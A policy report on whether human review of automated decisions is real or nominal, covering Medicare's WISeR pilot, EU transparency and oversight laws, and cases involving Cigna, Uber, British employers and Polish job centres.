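Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that EFF alleges inappropriately high denial rates, while CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay.

Both could be right. CMS chose these services because of past fraud, waste and inappropriate use, and it argues that refusing an unnecessary procedure protects the patient from pain, bleeding and infection. It also cites an earlier prior authorization programme for non-emergency ambulance rides, which an evaluation found had not harmed access to care or its quality. A careful clinician might therefore refuse many requests. But clinicians who accepted every recommendation the software made could also have a low refusal rate, if the software rarely recommended refusal.

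Refusal rates will also become harder to compare over time. Since July 2026, contractors have had to exempt doctors and suppliers who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved. Suppose a contractor receives 10,000 requests and refuses 30%. If it then exempts the doctors who sent 4,000 of those requests and had 5% refused, the refusal rate for the remaining requests is about 47%, even though the review itself hasn't changed.

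The evidence of harm to patients is also incomplete. It is good evidence of damaging delays, but it doesn't show whether a clinician eventually read the file. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited.

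Congress has not decided whether the programme will continue. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and the temporary spending law that left it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Why appeals are weak evidence

Appeals seem to offer an independent check on the first reviewer. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* reports that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorization refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. This doesn't show that most refusals were wrong, because about 88% were never appealed.

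The figures don't support that. Appeals reversed about 10% of all refusals, and 88% were never appealed. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, depending on the refusals nobody appealed. A sample of refusals gives a better estimate. The same article cites a 2022 inspector general's report, which found that 13% of refused requests had met Medicare's rules. The two sets of figures cover different periods, but the gap between 13% and 80% suggests that people mostly appeal when they have a strong case.

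A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. The doctor may have added a scan or a record of earlier treatment that the reviewer never saw, so the refusal could have been correct on the evidence available at the time. An insurer may also concede because fighting the appeal would cost more than the treatment.

A low reversal rate isn't reliable evidence of careful review either. Suppose one insurer's software is wrong in 2% of the refusals it recommends, and nobody checks them. A second insurer's software is wrong in 12%, but careful clinicians reduce the share of wrong refusals to 5%. If patients appeal at the same rate, the first insurer will probably lose fewer appeals, even though its review is only nominal.

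Appeals are especially uninformative in WISeR because nobody can formally appeal the refusal of a prior authorization request. An appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim, and Medicare has refused to pay it. Patients who go without the treatment therefore never appear in the appeal figures, even if the refusal was wrong.

Resubmissions include more of these patients, but many succeed because the doctor supplied a missing document. CMS's request for applications includes a more useful measure, the number of times a contractor reconsiders a request and concludes that it should have been approved the first time. This separates mistakes from incomplete paperwork. However, the contractor is judging its own work and loses money when it reverses a refusal, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample.

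CMS's own audits can avoid the selection problem if they examine randomly chosen refusals. But a count of wrong refusals wouldn't by itself measure human review, because accurate software would keep the count low even if nobody checked its recommendations. To show what the clinicians add, contractors would have to record the software's recommendation separately from the clinician's decision, including when the clinician approved the treatment.

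## What do European rules require platforms, employers and public bodies to show?

Patients in the Medicare pilot can't find out how many clinicians review refusals, but the EU already requires the largest online platforms to publish how many people moderate their content. Two other EU laws also deal with human review. One covers companies that manage workers through apps, and the other covers high-risk AI, which many employers and public bodies use. These laws will produce much less public evidence, and their main duties don't yet apply in most of the EU.

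### Moderator numbers and error rates

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that host users' posts, videos and listings. The Act allows platforms to remove content automatically, but they must give the user reasons, disclose any use of automation and offer an appeal. The strictest reporting rules apply to "very large" platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

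The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Very large platforms must publish twice a year and other services once. The very large platforms' reports include:

- the number of internal and external moderators, broken down by language;
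- how much of the moderation was done by people and how much by software;
- the software's accuracy, precision and recall;
- the number of appeals, the median time taken to decide them, and how many decisions the platform reversed.

The European Commission also requires these platforms to describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills.

That is more measurement than Canada's directive or any of the algorithm registers requires. The software's error rate is especially useful because an override rate means little without it. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software found. Neither measures how well the human moderators work.

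The reported error rate can even depend on the reviewers it is supposed to help check. Suppose software removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and users appeal against 30,000 of the wrongful removals. Careful reviewers restore 27,000 of those posts, while reviewers who approve nearly every removal restore 300. If the platform estimates its error rate from successful appeals, it will report 2.7% in the first case and 0.03% in the second, although the true rate is 5% in both. Nominal review would make the software look almost perfect. A blind second review of randomly chosen removals would avoid this problem.

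Readers can also use the moderator numbers to calculate the maximum average review time. If a platform reports 50 moderators for one language and 1.2 million human decisions in that language over six months, and each moderator reviews for 120 hours a month, the average decision can take at most 108 seconds.

The true average would probably be lower. A moderator who knows Dutch and German may appear in both totals, and moderators may also work on posts from outside the EU. They also spend time on posts they look at and leave up, which may not appear among the decisions. All of these make the calculated time too long, so a reader can use it to spot an implausible claim of careful review, but not to confirm that a plausible claim is true. To check appeals, a reader would also need to know how many moderators handle them.

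The platforms compile these figures themselves and sometimes correct them. Snap, which owns Snapchat, published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026, then replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (Snap, 2026). Snap kept the first version available, so readers can compare the two. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the moderator numbers among the disclosures that need better verification and recommends stronger auditing rules.

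### What an audit of appeals can prove

Automattic promises users of its blogging site Tumblr, on its *Digital Services Act* page, that if they appeal a moderation decision, "a human being will review it". If Tumblr has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, Automattic does not have to publish how many people review the appeals.

The DSA is less demanding than Tumblr's promise. A platform must decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. On a strict reading, a person has to contribute to each decision. A looser reading would allow software to propose the outcomes while a supervisor oversees thousands of them, so nobody might read a particular user's appeal. In Baum and Laux's terms, that arrangement would be a "switch" rather than a "gate".

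Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. A positive conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the platform complied, so the auditor doesn't have to examine every appeal.

An audit's overall opinion doesn't reliably show whether people handle appeals, because failing a single duty can make it negative. KPMG, which carries out many of these audits, reports that 19 platforms received negative overall opinions in the second year, though any of them could still have passed the part on appeals. Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

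Readers of an audit report need to find the auditor's conclusion on appeals and the test behind it. The report on the second audit of X, which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, lists the auditor's tests for each duty in an appendix, with their timing and results. A test of appeals could involve reading the policy, following one appeal through the system, or checking a sample of decided appeals, but only the sample would indicate how often a person took part.

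Even a sample may prove little. If an auditor checks 25 random appeals and finds a moderator's name on all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of all appeals lack a name. On a platform with two million appeals, software alone could still have decided some 220,000. The named moderators may also have reviewed appeals only nominally, which the auditor could detect only with a direct test such as seeded appeals.

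Auditors base some conclusions on whether a process exists rather than on its results. In its follow-up to the 2025 audit, X reports a "positive with comments" conclusion on its duty to inform users about outside bodies that settle disputes. According to X, the auditor recommended no measures because it acknowledged that the company had defined processes for meeting this duty. If an auditor assessed appeals the same way, the audit would establish that X had planned for people to handle them, but not that anyone had considered a user's arguments.

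Platforms also influence the standard and choose the auditor. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that the reports include compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves. An auditor can comment on a weak benchmark and still reach a positive conclusion. X hired a different firm after its first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). That doesn't prove that X wanted a gentler auditor, but there would have been no such suspicion if the regulator appointed auditors.

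### Human oversight of work platforms

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive has unusually detailed rules on human oversight of this software. Most of these rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

The directive covers decisions that software makes or supports, so a company can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the software's recommendations, as American agencies can under memo M-25-21. The table compares the directive's duties with the five claims in a promise of human review.

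| Claim | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person was present | A human being takes any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account | What that person must do before deciding |
| The person saw the evidence | The company gives written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Whether a person wrote the reasons or read the worker's file |
| The person had enough time | The company has "sufficient human resources" for oversight | How many people are sufficient |
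| The person had authority | Oversight staff have the competence, training and authority to override | Whether the person who signs suspensions counts as oversight staff |
| The person used that authority when needed | The company evaluates the effects of individual decisions at least every two years | Whether the evaluation must include a catch rate or an override rate |

The directive also protects oversight staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This addresses the fear that discouraged advisers in the Polish job centres from overruling the algorithm. However, the protection covers only the people responsible for "oversight and evaluation". A separate paragraph requires a human being to decide on suspensions, but it does not require that person to have competence, authority or protection. A company could employ two well-protected evaluators and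 leave the suspensions to junior staff with hourly targets. National laws could prevent this by applying the same conditions to both groups.

A worker can also ask for a review and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but it places the duty to reply on the company and doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the original decision. The worker has access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts. A driver who asks this person which trip led to a suspension may quickly learn whether anyone looked at that trip.

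Workers' representatives will see much more than the public. The company has to involve them in the two-yearly evaluation and send them information on it, along with its data protection assessment and a detailed description of the software. Individual workers and national authorities can get the information on the evaluation on request, but the company doesn't have to publish it. Representatives must also receive the number of workers and, on request, their average hours and income. They aren't entitled to the number of suspensions or the number of people who decide them, which they would need to calculate the time available for each case.

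The rule on evidence may be the strongest tool for checking a claim of human review. In a dispute under the directive, a national court must be able to order the company to disclose any relevant evidence it controls, even if it is confidential. A suspended courier's lawyer could ask for the log of when the reviewer opened the courier's file and when they confirmed the suspension. If those times are two seconds apart, the company will struggle to argue that a person considered the case.

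Data protection authorities will enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can build on their experience with Article 22 of the GDPR. They can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status.

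Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, published a count a day before the deadline that included only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Germany's upper house of parliament had asked the government for a bill on 25 September (Eurofound, 2026). France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had said it would be late. The Czech government has published a draft whose main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*).

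These counts don't show how well each national law covers human oversight. Much of the political argument is about a different part of the directive, the presumption that platform workers are employees. A country could act on that while doing little about the people who review suspensions. Laws on employment status like those in Malta and Cyprus don't necessarily cover reviewers.

Until a country adopts the directive, it generally doesn't give workers there rights against a private company, so a courier in Berlin can't yet use it to demand the company's evaluation. Other laws still apply, and in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully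 and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

### What the AI Act will put on record

The EU's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These are either systems that help people make decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits, asylum and policing, or AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act places duties on providers, who develop the systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text with this year's changes marked.

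| Duty | What the record contains about human review | Who will see it |
|---|---|---|
| Providers design the system so that people can oversee it | Instructions on how to interpret, override and stop it | Deployers, and usually the public through an EU database |
| Deployers assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | The Act prescribes no particular record | Inspectors who ask for evidence |
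| Providers and deployers keep logs for at least six months | Mostly the system's own activity | Inspectors |
| Some deployers assess the effects on fundamental rights | A description of the planned human oversight | The supervisory authority, and the public in summary for public bodies |
| Providers and public bodies register systems | Purpose, basic logic and instructions, but no figures on reviewers | The public, except for policing, migration and border systems |

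The design duty explicitly refers to automation bias. The provider must make it possible for reviewers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. This requirement applies to the software and its instructions, and a warning on the screen might be enough to satisfy it. Whether the warning works depends on the deployer's staff, whom the provider may never meet.

The logs required by the Act are of limited use for checking reviewers. They have to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act has no general requirement to log when a reviewer opened a file, how long they spent on it or whether they overruled the recommendation. A well-designed system may record all of this anyway, but an inspector can't assume that these records exist.

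Remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in camera footage by their face, is an exception. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately, and the log must identify them. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two may come from different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

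Separate verification by two people catches many more false matches than a second signature does. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they judge independently, together they catch 84%, compared with 60% if the second person always agrees with the first. An auditor can look for such agreement by measuring how often the two disagree. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to use such systems, don't need the second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

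Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers must complete the fundamental rights assessment before they first use a system. They must describe how they plan to implement human oversight, so this part of the assessment reviews a plan, as the peer review under Canada's directive does. Public bodies must also publish a summary of the findings in the EU database. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI has neither duty. It must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and must tell applicants that such a system helps make decisions about them. It doesn't have to publish anything about its reviewers.

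### A shorter entry for exempt systems

Providers can declare that a system on the list of sensitive uses is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They can do the same for a system that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, if it isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review". A promise of human review can therefore exempt a system from the rules on human oversight. None of these exemptions apply to systems that profile individuals.

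The provider still has to register an exempt system, and the public entry will show which condition for exemption the provider relies on. The entry would also have included a short summary of why the provider thinks the condition applies and a list of countries where the system was available, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted both items to reduce the burden on companies. The provider must keep its full assessment, and national authorities can request it.

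No one has checked that the exempt systems pose no significant risk, so the legislators' argument that a simpler entry is proportionate for such systems is unconvincing. Each provider has to write the full assessment anyway, so the public summary would have added perhaps a paragraph. It was also the only part in which an outsider could have read the reasoning.

### The dates now in force

The same regulation postponed most of these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

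| Systems | When the oversight, logging and assessment duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row could exempt private employers for years. If a provider first sells a hiring tool in mid-2027 and never significantly changes its design, the provider can keep selling new copies after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. An employer who buys one in 2029 would have no duty under the Act to assign competent people to oversee it. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, and could run an older benefits system without the required oversight until then.

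The regulation didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, but that duty depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which don't apply until December 2027. The public probably can't insist on complete entries before then.

The postponement leaves time to settle how inspectors will test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hiring tool has an override button and that the employer has trained its managers. An experiment could plant test applications among the real ones to show whether the managers notice when the tool wrongly rejects someone. It seems sensible to use checklists for every system and experiments for a random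 sample of those with the most serious effects. If the standards require only checklists, an employer could comply without learning how often its managers catch the tool's mistakes.

### Measurements, descriptions and challenges

Only the DSA requires organisations to regularly publish figures on the people who review automated decisions, and it applies to content moderation, where a mistake is usually less serious than a lost job or benefit.

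| Law | Measurements | Descriptions | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Moderators by language, software error rates, appeal times and reversals | Moderators' qualifications and training | The public |
| Platform Work Directive | None prescribed for reviewers | Evaluation of decisions and their effects, details of the software | Workers' representatives |
| AI Act | None prescribed for reviewers | Oversight design, planned oversight, registered purpose | Inspectors, with some information for the public |

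The Platform Work Directive may still produce better evidence than the DSA in some companies. Worker representatives who take part in an evaluation can ask for override rates or a blind second review, and they know which suspensions their members consider wrong. Readers of a DSA report have only the columns in its template. But many platform workers have no representatives with the time and expertise to make such requests.

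No regulator or court appears to have used the DSA's staffing figures to rule that a platform's human review was nominal. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) uses the figures to identify languages that platforms' moderators don't cover. On average, the languages X's moderators don't cover account for 31% of tweets in the countries where those languages are official. Zero is the most informative staffing figure a platform can publish, because if no moderator knows a language, nobody can properly judge an appeal written in it without translation software. The paper's findings concern moderation in general, though, and don't show how X decided any particular appeal.

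HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, looked at timing instead. It found that TikTok's and X's processing times were highly standardised, and took this as a sign of large-scale automated decisions that the platforms had failed to label. The suspicion is reasonable, since people take longer over some cases than others. But a platform might also send replies at fixed intervals after a person has decided. A regulator could settle the question by comparing reply times with the moderators' activity logs, which HateAid can't see.

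Reversals by outside bodies are weaker evidence. Independent dispute-settlement bodies under the DSA reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. As with insurance appeals, people mostly pursue the cases they expect to win. Users can also go to these bodies without first appealing to the platform, so the platform may never have promised human review in some of the overturned cases.

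## How has nominal review been exposed?

Leaked records, lawsuits or a regulator's questions exposed most known cases of nominal review. The organisation usually already held the decisive evidence, or couldn't produce any when a court asked for it. Registers and mandatory public reports have contributed very little.

### Cigna's monthly scorecards

The American insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. If they match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, who signs the refusal.

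In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organisation, reported on internal records showing that Cigna's doctors signed refusals for more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, they would have taken 50,000 hours, which is the work of about 208 doctors each reviewing for 120 hours a month over the same two months.

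The records came from Cigna's own management system. Each month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor had spent 240 hours on review in those months, each claim would have received an average of about seven seconds. The number of denials per doctor was therefore enough to rule out careful review, even without the 1.2-second figure.

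In interviews, former Cigna doctors confirmed that the spreadsheet's figures represented refusals, and one said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that PXDX refusals were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It also called the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them "incorrect", but didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in an interview carried by OPB that the system automatically approves some claims. Cigna also argued that automation gives doctors more time for complex reviews. That may well be true, but it is a reason to automate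 simple refusals openly, and it leaves unclear what the doctor's signature adds.

The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong, but an outside reviewer found that one was. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had appealed against the refusal of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. But the reviewer had to decide whether the test was necessary, not whether anyone at Cigna had read the file. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against PXDX refusals, or about 15,000 of the 300,000, and each would have seen only their own case.

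A leak exposed Cigna's PXDX system, and no disclosure duty helped. Cigna had run the system for more than a decade before the leak, although many states already required a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as the reporter described it, raised "some red flags". A regulator could have found the same problem by counting the refusals each doctor signed, which Arizona's new signature rule makes possible.

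Less extreme figures are much harder to interpret. According to a later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorization request and four and a half for a decision on hospital discharge. A former medical director named Day recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. They may have been right, but four minutes is long enough to read a short file, so the figure alone isn't enough to show that review was nominal.

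Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). They allege that its doctors used PXDX to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. He also found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, though he let them try again (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). Evidence that nobody read a patient's file doesn't by itself establish that the insurer owed the money.

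By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed March 2027 as the deadline for finishing their arguments on whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of a class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

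### What Uber had to prove in court

Nobody leaked Uber's records. Uber lost in court because it didn't produce enough evidence that its reviewers mattered.

Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for suspected fraud. In 2021 it told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that an account was closed only if two of the team's employees agreed. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court accepted this explanation as evidence of "meaningful human intervention". WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the judgment, gives the same reason, that two employees took the final decision.

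The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber hadn't shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the investigators worked in Kraków, and Uber hadn't shown that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account for good.

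The two courts heard much the same account of Uber's procedure. The first accepted the description, while the second wanted evidence that people had affected the outcome. A driver has almost no way to disprove a description of an office in Kraków, and Uber held the records, so it was reasonable to expect Uber to produce them. A requirement for two signatures didn't help the company either, since two people can approve a case without really reviewing it as easily as one can.

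Uber's defence might have succeeded if it had included an override rate. If, for example, the software had flagged 1,000 drivers and the team had cleared 200 of them after investigating, Uber could have shown that its employees did more than confirm the software's flags.

The court did accept that the fourth driver had received real human intervention. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The interview is reasonable evidence that a person considered the case, but it can't show whether the interviewer was free to overrule the software.

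#### A circular right to information

The drivers also wanted to know how the software had reached its conclusions. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three linked judgments against Uber and its competitor Ola, Metikoš (2023) explains that the appeal court limited this right to solely automated decisions. A driver may therefore have to prove that the human review was nominal before getting information that could help prove it.

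Metikoš prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader view. In 2020, the authority granted a request for information about a decision that wasn't fully automated. That view is better for checking human review, because a person can sign a decision that rests almost entirely on a score. The Amsterdam court reduced this problem by expecting Uber to substantiate its claim of human involvement, but the driver had to go to court first.

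The Ola judgments dealt mainly with access to information. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. On appeal, the drivers' requests covered Ola's "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated rides. The appeal court required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

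Both companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. Fountain Court (2023) reports that the court considered a complete refusal disproportionate, given the effect of unexplained dismissals and discipline on drivers. Jacob Turner, who wrote that account, had advised the drivers' lawyer. Metikoš, who wasn't on the drivers' legal team, describes this part of the ruling similarly.

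The drivers didn't get an explanation straight away after winning their case. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order for two of them and imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). ADCU, the drivers' union, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding the information.

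#### The regulator's fine

The €825 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 came from a separate complaint, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed with France's regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

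CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", rather than nominal review, in Uber's decisions to block drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both statements can be true if the review happened after the block, when the driver had already lost income. Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board, but has appealed against the fine.

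During the period that the appeal court examined, Uber told users in its mandatory privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate accounts for fraud, which casts some doubt on its defence that people made the decisions. But BDK Advokati mentions the notice as background, not as one of the court's reasons, and drivers had already lost their accounts by the time they sued.

### The ICO's questions to employers

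The ICO's recruitment inquiry was less adversarial. Over 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*. Most believed that their software only supported managers' decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at weaker candidates' scores or answers. In some cases, these candidates were rejected without anyone intervening.

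Looking separately at low-scoring candidates exposed the problem. An average review time would have hidden it, because the minutes spent on strong candidates make up for the seconds spent on weak ones. An employer could find this in its own records by comparing review times, or the share of applications opened, across scores.

The ICO describes its inquiry as "not an audit or investigation" and concludes only that many of the employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. It doesn't name them or say how many had only nominal review. Its example of the manager who glances at red candidates illustrates the legal test well but isn't a measurement.

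The employers weren't a random sample. Those willing to talk to a regulator may be unusually careful about data protection, so other employers could be worse. But the ICO set out to examine major employers and recruitment platforms, which may receive more applications than most and rely more on scores. The inquiry is good evidence that nominal review happens at several employers that believed they were avoiding it, though it doesn't show how common the practice is nationwide.

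The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals automated rejections entirely. This figure covers rejections made without human involvement, so it doesn't measure how many managers approve rejections without reading the application.

Data protection law required some paperwork that might have revealed the problem earlier. Organisations must assess the risks before using personal data in ways likely to seriously affect people. But many employers had no such assessment or had one that did too little to reduce the risks, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026). A regulator could treat a missing assessment as a reason to ask questions. Even a completed assessment wouldn't show whether managers read applications,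 because an employer that sincerely believed they did would have recorded that belief.

The ICO told employers either to give candidates the legal safeguards for automated decisions or to make sure that a person meaningfully considers every candidate. It announced no fines, which is a fair exchange for voluntary cooperation. The inquiry also gathered its evidence in under a year, while the French drivers waited about six years for a decision on their complaint. But rejected candidates can't tell from the report whether the employer that rejected them was among those the ICO described.

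### Poland's override statistics

Official statistics have come closest to exposing nominal review. They show that Polish job centre advisers changed fewer than 1% of an algorithm's categorisations, though advisers may have made so few changes because the algorithm was accurate.

Later research makes that innocent explanation hard to accept. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that when the ministry built the algorithm, it misconceived the basic variable and fitted the formula to its prior assumptions instead of to the results of its analyses.

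Showing that the formula was badly built doesn't measure its error rate, which is hard to define here because the categories were partly a policy choice. But if the algorithm put even 10% of people in the wrong category, the advisers could have corrected at most one error in ten.

The system scored answers to 24 questions on how far someone was from the labour market and how ready they were to work, according to the Eticas Foundation. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first of three categories, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. A person's category determined what help they could apply for, and the rules made it difficult to change category.

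The digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon based its report on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The interviews were important because an override rate can't show why advisers agree with a computer. The group recommended a right to appeal against the categorisation.

The published law was less useful. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, it set out three categories but not who belonged in each. The ministry refused several times to release the criteria to researchers and activists, and part of the explanation of how they worked came from leaked internal documents. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* likewise found the selection mechanism only in the software, not in any legal act. A duty to publish the criteria would have made it easier to judge the algorithm, and therefore to interpret the override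 rate.

### What auditors have found

State auditors have the powers to settle a case like Uber's or Cigna's, but the Dutch and New York audits described earlier mostly examined paperwork, enforcement and data access. An organisation could correct every fault those audits found and still have reviewers who approve every recommendation without reading it.

Auditors could add a small check of access logs without much expense. If they checked 50 random refusals and found that nobody had opened the main document in 30 of them, the true share of refusals with an unopened main document would probably be between about 45% and 74%.

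### Why disclosure duties have found so little

None of the exposures at Cigna, Uber, the British employers or the Polish job centres began with a register entry, a mandatory public report or a requirement that gets stricter as the stakes rise. Some disclosures came close to exposing nominal review. The DSA's staffing figures show which languages a platform has no moderators for, and Uber's privacy notice mentioned automated deactivation. The records from Medicare's WISeR pilot came from a lawsuit, and the published accounts don't give the time clinicians spent on a file.

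Existing disclosure duties can't have deterred much nominal review, because hardly any of them require figures that would embarrass a company that practises it. Canada's departments don't have to publish override rates, and the Dutch register accepts a sentence saying that an official decides. A duty that did require such figures could prevent nominal review before there was a scandal to find. For example, an insurer that had to publish the number of refusals per doctor might hire more doctors before its first report.

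Some duties are also too recent to judge, such as the DSA's common reporting format, or not yet in force, such as the AI Act's main oversight rules. Absence from the list of exposures is weak evidence against these duties, but stronger evidence against older measures such as Canada's 2019 directive.

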